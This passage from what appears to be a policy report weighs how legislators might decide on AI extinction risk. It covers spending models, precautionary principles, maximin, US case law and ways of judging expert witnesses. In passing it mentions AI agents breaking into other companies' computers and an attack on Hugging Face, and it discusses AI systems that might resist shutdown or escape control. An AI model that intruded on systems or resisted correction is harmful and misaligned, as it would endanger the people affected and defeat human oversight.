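| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as two more lives like the present one | 29.5% |

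Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between zero and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

In the runs with no spending, the risk is low and the remedies are ineffective, which is roughly what skeptics expect. By Jones's approximate formula, with the other baseline values unchanged, a government should spend nothing if the risk over the decade is below about a third of 1 percent. Spread evenly up to 2100, the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts comes to about 0.4 percent a decade, which would justify some spending by Congress, while the superforecasters' median comes to about 0.05 percent, which would justify none. Their disagreement about probabilities therefore becomes a disagreement about whether to spend tens of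 billions of dollars or more every year, and the model can't settle either one. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

Jones also assumes that people will develop AI whatever the government does, so his model covers spending to make AI safer but leaves out the benefits people would give up without it, as they would under a pause. In an earlier model, from 2024, he asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worthwhile if AI also helped people live longer.

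Counting only present lives therefore answers just part of the Pascal objection. It replaces an infinite loss with a very large finite one, so a tiny probability of disaster no longer outweighs every other consideration. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the probabilities are guesses, and neither model includes evidence about how well a law would work.

### Precaution, weak and strong

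The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Under its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, limits this to "cost-effective" measures. The weak form doesn't determine which measures to take, so someone could accept it and vote for incident reporting, a pause or neither, depending on how she judged the drawbacks of each.

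The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. A group of scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, endorsed this version in 1998. For AI, it would mean that nobody could train a more capable model before showing that it was safe.

Advocates of the precautionary principle don't always say which form of it they mean. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article on what states owe one another, first states the principle as a rule against postponing preventive measures where delay may have irreversible consequences. A few pages later it calls for "extreme caution" whenever an innovation might do serious harm and the probability is unclear. Most governments could agree to the first version, but the second might stop almost any new technology.

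Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, made the best-known criticism of strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He largely accepts the weak form, but objects that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction. A government that bans nuclear power because of the risk of accidents may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. One that keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain the drug is safe leaves patients without a treatment that might help them. Sunstein argues that the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, often because the ones they notice are easier to picture.

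His objection applies to a ban on superintelligence. Nobody can prove that either advanced AI or a ban is safe. A ban might delay treatments for fatal diseases, or leave development to a government that ignores it. The strong principle, applied consistently, would forbid both building the technology and banning it.

Supporters of a ban can reply that humanity can still have a useful technology after a ten-year delay but cannot undo extinction. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein accepts that it can be worth making sacrifices to keep options open while people learn more, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. This helps the case for a temporary pause if researchers would learn something during it. It does little to support a permanent ban, which closes an option. Delay also does irreversible harm to some people, such as patients who die while a cure is delayed.

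### Choosing the least bad worst case

Under *maximin*, a decision-maker compares only the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities. On the simplest description of the AI problem, it supports a ban on superintelligence, because building it could at worst cause extinction, while a ban could at worst leave the world poorer.

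Maximin is absurd as a general rule for living. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash, so under maximin he should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

Defenders of maximin therefore limit when it applies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense when people had no good way to judge the probabilities, cared little about gains above what the safest option guaranteed, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to work out when precaution is reasonable. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block any proposal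 by inventing a catastrophe. Sunstein similarly proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" in *Laws of Fear* for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can state. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he again defended maximin for some such cases, but warned that it can be very costly and that people usually know something about the odds.

AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and the estimates are poor enough that a legislator could reasonably say she has no usable probability. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether extinction is a realistic outcome. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because if AI could cure cancer or lift a billion people out of poverty, the gains above the guaranteed minimum would matter a great deal to the people who received them.

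Maximin has another problem when a government can't control everyone who might build superintelligence. If the United States bans it and another country builds it, Americans may die anyway. The worst outcome is then the same with or without an American ban, so maximin doesn't favor either policy. To break the tie, a legislator would have to ask which policy makes that outcome less likely, which brings back the probabilities she was trying to avoid. A ban that every country obeyed wouldn't have this problem, so maximin is a better argument for an enforceable international agreement than for the Sanders-Casar bill alone.

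### What Congress may do without proof

The Constitution doesn't require Congress to use any of these rules. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes selling access to AI models across the country, and courts uphold most economic laws if they can think of a rational basis for them. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a cable television case, the Supreme Court said that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), it said that legislatures have wide discretion where medical and scientific opinion is uncertain. A court would therefore rarely strike down a law because the danger it addresses is speculative, though that may be a good reason for legislators to vote against the bill.

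Courts require stronger evidence when a law restricts constitutional rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had studies that linked the games to aggression but couldn't show that the games caused it, and because the law restricted speech, that uncertainty counted against the state. A developer could argue that publishing a model's files is also speech, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. If the developer won, a ban on open models would need much stronger evidence than a duty to test them would.

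An agency has less freedom to act than Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Licensing frontier models would almost certainly count, so an existing agency that set up a licensing system under an old, general law would risk having it struck down. An agency must also explain its rule and support it with a record of evidence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they usually look for a reasoned connection between the agency's findings and its decision.

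Besides informing the public, the reporting laws help agencies defend stricter rules in court. An agency that had collected several years of incident reports and test results would have a much easier time than one that started with a survey of experts.

### Benzene and leaded gasoline

Two cases from the same period show how much depends on a statute's wording. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had good evidence of harm at high exposures but very little at 10 parts per million or below. Taking a position close to the strong form of precaution, it reasoned that since nobody had found a safe level for a chemical that causes cancer, the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

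The Supreme Court rejected the rule by five votes to four in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion had a majority, but later courts have followed Justice John Paul Stevens's. He read the statute as requiring OSHA to find first that the existing limit left workers with a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor as significant. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could lean toward protecting workers when the evidence was mixed, but it had to show a danger. It eventually did the analysis and adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987.

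*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) had the opposite outcome. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. A company that made lead additives objected that the agency couldn't prove that lead from cars had harmed anyone, since people also absorbed it from food, water and paint. The Clean Air Act let the EPA act against fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled five to four that people can be in danger before anyone is hurt. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation". He also read "endanger" as covering both the probability and the severity of harm, so a smaller chance of a greater harm could be enough. Congress approved of this approach and in 1977 amended the act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated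 to endanger" health.

The Supreme Court's benzene decision didn't overrule *Ethyl*, because the cases interpreted different statutes. The decisions are also similar, since both required the agency to have some evidence, and Congress had decided roughly how much. In *Ethyl*, the EPA won with a record of studies on lead in people's blood, and Wright did not allow it to act on a hunch. In the benzene case, Stevens did not require OSHA to be certain before acting.

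Congress will have to make the same decision for AI. If a statute used the 1977 wording, an agency could cite *Ethyl* to argue that even a small chance of extinction endangers the public. If it required a significant risk, developers would cite the benzene case, and both sides could cite published estimates, which range from well above one in a thousand to far below it. Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act sets a higher bar for its emergency orders by requiring the catastrophic risk to be "imminent". The attack on Hugging Face might support an order against a model about to break into hospitals, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that extinction was imminent while there was still time to prevent it. A legislator who wants the power to cover loss of control should probably drop the word "imminent", while one who worries more about misuse of the power should keep it.

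Congress could also reverse the burden of proof, as it has for new drugs. The agency could then block a model's release without showing that the model was dangerous, but it would still have to explain its refusal.

### Circular A-4

Even when a statute permits a rule, the White House usually reviews its costs and benefits. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, still governs this review. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, quotes the order's main instructions to agencies, which are to choose the approach with the largest net benefits, "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach", and to consider effects that are hard to quantify as well as those they can measure. So if Congress told an agency to take precautions against AI catastrophe, the review couldn't override that requirement.

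The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, a guide from the president's budget office. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. In January 2025 the White House (2025) ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one, and the office did so that February.

The change matters for distant disasters because of the *discount rate*, the percentage by which analysts reduce a benefit's value for each year of delay. The 2003 guide tells agencies to use 3 and 7 percent, while the Biden version used 2 percent for most purposes. Suppose a rule would bring the $34 billion benefit thirty years from now. That benefit is worth about $19 billion today at 2 percent, $14 billion at 3 percent, and only $4.5 billion at 7 percent. At 7 percent, a rule that cost $5 billion would cost more than its benefit is worth, even if everyone agreed on the danger.

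The 2003 guide has a method for benefits that nobody can measure. An agency can work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, which is the same as Posner's backward calculation. An agency writing an AI rule would probably have to rely on this method.

Recent practice suggests that such a rule would meet skepticism. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules while it looked for better methods, because the old figures suggested more certainty than the science supported. An administration that finds deaths from air pollution too uncertain to price, after decades of research, is unlikely to accept a price for extinction. But Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the EPA's legal duties haven't changed, because the Clean Air Act, not the budget office, sets the test for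 those rules. The Department of Transportation's April 2026 rule also allows exceptions. Its officials may skip the analysis if they give a good reason, or adopt a rule that fails it if they explain why, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

Agencies also face an obstacle unrelated to the size of the danger. The order that revived the old guide requires them to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and a new AI department would have none of its own to offer.

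### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress has already legislated on extinction once, with little controversy. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks in the next thirty years, covering pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. The assessment had to estimate each threat's likelihood and consequences separately, but only where credible estimates were feasible. The government also had to plan how to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe.

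A research center that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months late. Henry Willis and his colleagues gave AI its own chapter. They concluded that the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were likely to grow over the following decade, while those from asteroids and volcanoes would stay about the same.

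The act created no duties for AI developers, so it is a precedent for studying and preparing for the danger, but not for coercing anyone. It does show that members of both parties were willing to legislate on the risk of extinction before anyone had proved that AI could cause it. It requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due in the early 2030s unless Congress asks for one sooner.

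## What kinds of knowledge the claims require, and who has them

Agencies that regulate AI need a record of evidence, and senators voting on AI laws need witnesses they can trust. Many witnesses tell them that AI may destroy humanity and that governments should therefore regulate it. That argument combines five claims, and hardly anyone knows enough to speak with authority on all five.

| Claim | Training or experience that helps | Where it stops helping |
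|---|---|---|
| What AI systems can do | Building and testing models; computer security; laboratory biology for claims about weapons | Testers can report what a model did, but not what its successors will do or how people will use them |
| Whether people can control them | Research on alignment and oversight; security engineering; running hazardous plants | Nobody has ever had to control a system more capable than its overseers |
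| How likely a disaster is | All of the above, plus forecasting, accident investigation and the history of technology | Nobody has a record of predicting comparable events |
| What a given law would achieve | Law, economics, public administration, diplomacy, experience of enforcement | Knowing how rules work doesn't reveal how dangerous the technology is |
| What risk is acceptable | Ethics and risk analysis can clarify the choice; people who would bear the risk know what they stand to lose | No training entitles one person to choose for everyone else |

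A witness can move from one kind of claim to another within a minute. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the field is trying to build superintelligence and "we don't know how to do that safely". A machine-learning researcher is well placed to check this, because she can look for a method and test it. Scher also said that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". This forecast is a much stronger claim, since people can fail to understand a technology and still avoid disaster. A senator would need other evidence to judge what a law would do.

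The question of acceptable risk is different because more knowledge can't settle it. A risk analyst can tell a senator what dangers society tolerates from dams and aircraft, and a philosopher can point out inconsistencies in her views. But if a law delays a cancer treatment to reduce a small chance of extinction, neither has any special right to decide that patients should wait.

### Goldman's five tests

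On the other claims, the senator often has to choose between experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy article, asked how a layperson could do this sensibly without becoming an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what qualified people think of each expert, including any formal credentials;
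- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's past record.

The senator may be unable to check technical premises, but she can notice if one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, but he warns that a quick, polished speaker may only be a practiced debater.

Counting experts is less reliable than it looks, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why. Suppose an expert would warn of a danger 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent if it weren't. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so a senator who thought the danger 50 percent likely should raise that estimate to 80 percent. If a second, equally reliable expert investigates independently and also warns of the danger, the two warnings together are 16 times as likely if the danger is real,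 and the estimate rises to about 94 percent.

But the second expert may simply follow the first. In general, for two experts X and Y, the combined ratio is:

[P(X warns | danger) / P(X warns | no danger)] × [P(Y warns | X warns, danger) / P(Y warns | X warns, no danger)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when there is no danger as when there is, the second factor is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time. For Y's agreement to count, Y must have had some chance of catching X's mistake, for instance by running his own experiment or looking hard for flaws in X's reasoning.

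Many people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had read the same books and papers, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent investigations. The same is true of skeptics who repeat each other. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, his choice is evidence about the leader. The objection is fair, but it helps the senator only if she knows how the follower chose.

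### Hinton against LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are a hard case for these tests. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. LeCun thought the risk of an AI takeover was tiny, and in November 2023 Hinton complained on X that LeCun was giving almost no weight to "the opinions of many other equally qualified experts". A year later, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that warnings of an existential threat were "complete B.S."

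Hinton's complaint relies on how many experts hold a view, so it is only as strong as those experts' independence. It also applies to Hinton, since equally qualified people disagree with him. He seems to accept this. In 2024 he said he personally put the existential risk above 50 percent but gave the public a figure of 10 to 20 percent to account for others' views.

Neither Hinton nor LeCun has credentials that make him the better judge of AI risk. Both won the Turing Award and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but those prizes honor work on making neural networks learn, not on predicting what they will do to society. As for conflicts of interest, LeCun worked for Meta when he made these remarks, while Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely.

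Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best test, because an outsider can often check a prediction she couldn't have made herself, as anyone outdoors can confirm an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton has since said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In 2022 LeCun said a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots were correctly answering questions like this one about the table. Hinton expected too much of AI and LeCun too little, and each mistake fits the view he holds now.

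The tests therefore don't favor either expert. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also casts doubt on whether a layperson can reliably reach a better-justified judgment by assessing the experts, though it agrees that she would do even worse by trying to settle the technical issue herself. The senator might get further by asking Hinton and LeCun narrower questions whose answers she could check before the next election, such as what each expects AI agents to do within two years.

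### Understanding a field without working in it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, studied whether people must practice a science to understand it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their scheme, describes several levels of knowledge. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", a fact short enough to print on a beer mat. Someone can know how a bishop moves without being able to play chess. Popular understanding goes deeper but is appropriate only for settled science. People can also read a field's own papers, but may not know which ones its researchers take seriously.

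The two highest levels are more useful for judging witnesses. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to understand and discuss that work without being able to do it, which usually takes years of conversation with practitioners. Collins himself is a good example. He spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and can discuss the subject well although he can't run the experiments or do the mathematics. In a 2006 test, nine physicists compared his answers to technical questions with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

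An engineer who trains frontier models has contributory expertise in what they can do. A lawyer or congressional aide who has talked with such engineers for years might have enough interactional expertise to notice when an engineer dodges a question. A senator who has read one popular book on AI may be less able to judge the issue than she thinks, whichever side the book takes, because the science is unsettled and a popular account can make a live dispute look finished.

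Contributory expertise doesn't require a degree either. The person who maintains a hospital's computers may know better than any professor how long it would take to replace them. That knowledge matters for both the resilience program and the fear of cyberattacks.

### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), Nathan Ballantyne, a philosopher then at Fordham University, wrote about experts who speak on subjects they don't know. He gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such treatments and found no such effect, and Pauling accused them of fraud.

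Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls a *hybridized question*, one that needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hybridized question, and whether Congress should ban superintelligence draws on even more fields. Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows how a strong expert can go wrong on such questions. He knew how well neural networks could learn to read scans, but the future of the job also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals buy equipment and who is liable for a missed tumor.

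Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing and thinks they seldom work:

1. The other field has no relevant evidence or skills.
2. The expert's own field has already settled the question.
3. The expert's skills carry over to the new field.

The first excuse is sometimes good. Ballantyne accepts that astrologers know things he doesn't, but he ignores them because their methods don't work. Some skeptics treat the theory of superintelligence in much the same way, as an elaborate literature about something nobody has seen. This view was easier to defend before AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and a skeptic would still have to know the literature fairly well to show that it is worthless.

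The second excuse can't be right for both sides, and a question that experts still dispute this fiercely probably has no conclusive answer. Ballantyne counters the third with psychological research on how poorly people apply skills in unfamiliar settings. In one study, experimenters told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. About three-quarters gave a number. Engineers make a similar mistake when they assume that people will follow a statute the way a computer follows code, as do lawyers who assume that a developer has a complete list of what its model can do.

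Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that people can justify making judgments outside their expertise more often than most philosophers have recognized, provided they know when and to whom to defer. Hinton's lower public estimate is a reasonable example of such deference. He has also been modest about policy, telling CNN in 2023 that he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us."

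In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. In AI, the answer determines who counts as a trespasser. Most machine-learning professors are outsiders if the people who have written about superintelligence for twenty years define the field, but many of those writers are outsiders if the professors define it.

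Ballantyne thinks experts can keep asking questions in other fields but should be less confident about the answers. They can learn the other field, work with people who know it, make a narrower claim or speak conditionally. For example, a computer scientist could tell Congress that a limit on computation will slow the training of more capable models if officials can enforce it, and leave the question of whether they can to people with enforcement experience. A committee could make this easier by asking every witness which of the five claims their experience covers, and by seating engineers and former regulators on the same panel.

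### What AI researchers know about safety arguments

The division between fields exists even among people who work on AI. Severin Field, then a fellow at a research program on AI risk in Cambridge, emailed a survey to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. Most of the people he emailed were NeurIPS conference authors. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from his own fellowship. About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

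Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters, one around the idea of AI as a controllable tool and the other around AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The clusters are of answers, and Field doesn't report how many people held each set of beliefs.

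A large majority (78 percent in the survey's abstract, 77 in its table) agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43 percent also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. Someone can think researchers should be concerned about a danger and still think people overstate it, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of AI experts expect a catastrophe.

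Respondents also rated their knowledge of several terms, including *instrumental convergence*. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching machine is an example. About 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Just 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, a figure that Field in places mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it.

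The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about these ideas. Among respondents familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the other respondents.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is plausible, because a person who has never considered why a machine might resist shutdown will probably assume that shutting it down is easy. If Field is right, a skeptical professor's opinion on controlling AI deserves less weight than her position would normally give it.

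Concern could also lead to knowledge, because people who already worry about AI look for books about the danger and learn their vocabulary, while people who find the idea silly don't bother. People who know astrological terms are probably also more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that skeptics doubt it because they know too little. Field mentions self-selection only as a possible flaw in his sample, because people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

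The survey can't separate these explanations, since it measured knowledge and belief at the same time. Field also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. The warnings had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against ignorance as the explanation, since a few minutes of reading may not be enough to change an expert's mind.

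People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Some 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, which is much of the idea behind instrumental convergence. Field tested people on terms used by those worried about AI safety, but not on other relevant subjects, such as how factories and hospitals adopt new machines. A skeptic might have written a survey about those subjects and found serious gaps in the safety researchers' knowledge.

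The link between knowledge and belief was also weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Field's comparisons between professions are even less reliable. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and the average scores he gives for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of seven. The survey is good evidence that many AI experts have never studied the arguments about control, but it offers little evidence of why they doubt them.

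### What the experts disagree about

If experts disagree because they have different moral values, a better experiment won't bring them to agree. In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong investigated whether differing values explain experts' disagreements. They studied guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features interviews with scientists and executives. They used language models to break each argument into premises, including unstated ones. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements at the root of each dispute.

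| Type of root disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could many good AI systems stop a bad one? | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually? | 25.7% |
| Factual | Did past countermeasures work in comparable cases? | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | How bad would an outcome be? | 11.1% |

Most of the small remainder concerned definitions, so values played a minor part. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over how things work or what will happen.

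LeCun's dispute with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy fits the pattern. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures, as they always have. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible and compares it to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks control would require enormously complex software to run without faults for a century or more, and that the usual cycle of attack and repair fails if the first serious attack kills everyone.

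Machine-learning expertise is useful for judging how fast models will improve, but whether countermeasures usually arrive in time is a question for historians and security specialists. They would first have to decide which past cases resemble AI.

The method has limits. Fridman's guests are not a sample of experts, and a language model may invent an unstated premise that the speaker would reject. Koçak and colleagues also analyzed the reasons people gave, which may not be their actual reasons. But an earlier study brought worried people and skeptics together for months, which gave unstated values plenty of time to come out, and there too the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize that many of those disagreements came from broad differences in worldview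 that went beyond AI. That is compatible with Koçak and colleagues' finding, because a worldview includes beliefs about how quickly societies change as well as moral values.

The finding is also only about the danger, not about what the law should do about it. Two senators could agree on the chance of extinction and still disagree about how much freedom or medical progress to give up to reduce it. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on AI and jobs. Both thought AI would eliminate jobs, but they disagreed partly about what society owes the people who lose them.

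### How well experts predict

Much of the dispute is about the future, so it matters how well experts can predict it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subjects than well-informed outsiders. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

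Tetlock later found people who could do much better. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues called the most accurate 2 percent or so of their volunteers superforecasters. Most of the questions were about geopolitical events within the next year, so forecasters soon learned whether they were right. Tetlock's methods include gathering varied evidence and guarding against common biases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these methods work in geopolitics, but argue that training can't produce good forecasts where there is little useful evidence.

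AI progress is somewhere in between, because forecasters can check predictions about test scores within a few years. So far they have mostly guessed too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of difficult mathematics problems by the following June. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent, and the best model scored 50 percent.

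The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a similar result. Its superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute scored the tournament's early questions, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and how much they worried about extinction.

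This counts in favor of people who know the technology. It also weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. But predicting test scores is different from predicting catastrophes, and forecasters who underestimated how well AI would do on an exam might still overestimate what it will do in the world, as Hinton overestimated what it would do in radiology. A good record on the first of the five claims is therefore only modest evidence of good judgment on the third.

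### Yudkowsky and the missing degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, never attended high school or college, and his critics sometimes treat this as a reason to ignore him. On Goldman's account, credentials matter because they show that qualified people have tested someone, but other evidence can show this too. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss Yudkowsky's work in their textbook, the standard one on AI. This is a better sign of competence in the theory of control than a degree in an unrelated subject would be.

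Yudkowsky's record is mixed. Around 2000, when he was about 20, he expected dangerous molecular machines within a decade or so, and they didn't arrive. In 2022 he gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach the Olympiad gold standard by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher with a doctorate in computer science, gave 8 percent. AI did reach it, which favors Yudkowsky by two to one, but that isn't much, since both thought it unlikely.

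The stronger objection to Yudkowsky is that he makes claims outside his expertise. In a 2023 article in Time, he wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He also said that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The first statement is at least about the subject he has studied for most of his life. The second depends on how nuclear-armed states respond to attacks, and neither his work on AI nor a doctorate in machine learning would make him an authority on that.

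### Ethicists and engineers

Technical and non-technical people each tell the other group that it doesn't understand. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told NBC that companies should set the rules for AI because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". That would disqualify most ethicists, social scientists and members of Congress. Schmidt was right that outsiders know less about unreleased models, but this is mainly because companies don't let them look, which a reporting law could change. Collins couldn't do the physics but could convince physicists that he was one of them, which is good evidence that an outsider with enough access can understand a technical field.

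Critics have also accused technical experts of ignoring relevant scholarship. In 2020 a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun commented that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, who then helped lead Google's team on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She told him to listen to the scholars who had been trying to explain this.

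LeCun had the expertise to describe how training data affects a program's output. But the harm a system does also depends on who buys it, whom they use it on and whether those people can appeal, and scholars who study these questions know more about them than he does. Gebru has training in both the technical and the social questions, including a Stanford doctorate in computer vision. Ballantyne recommends this kind of combination, though few people have time to acquire it. Gebru's expertise in present harms still isn't enough to determine whether a future system could escape control. Deciding whether a police force should use facial recognition likewise takes more than LeCun's technical knowledge.

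### Are builders the only judges, or the worst ones?

Schmidt's remark is a version of the common view that only people who build AI should speak about its dangers. Others think that builders are too close to their work to judge it. Both views judge people by occupation. It would be fairer to ask, for each claim, whether a person has the evidence and skills it requires and whether others can check what she says.

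By that standard, builders are the best witnesses on what their newest models can do, because they often see a model's behavior months before anyone else. They have useful but incomplete knowledge of whether people can control it, and no special knowledge of what a law would achieve. If only practitioners could speak on a subject, Dario Amodei couldn't comment on regulation, and LeCun couldn't predict that it would concentrate power. The rule wouldn't end the argument either, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all helped to build the technology and still disagree.

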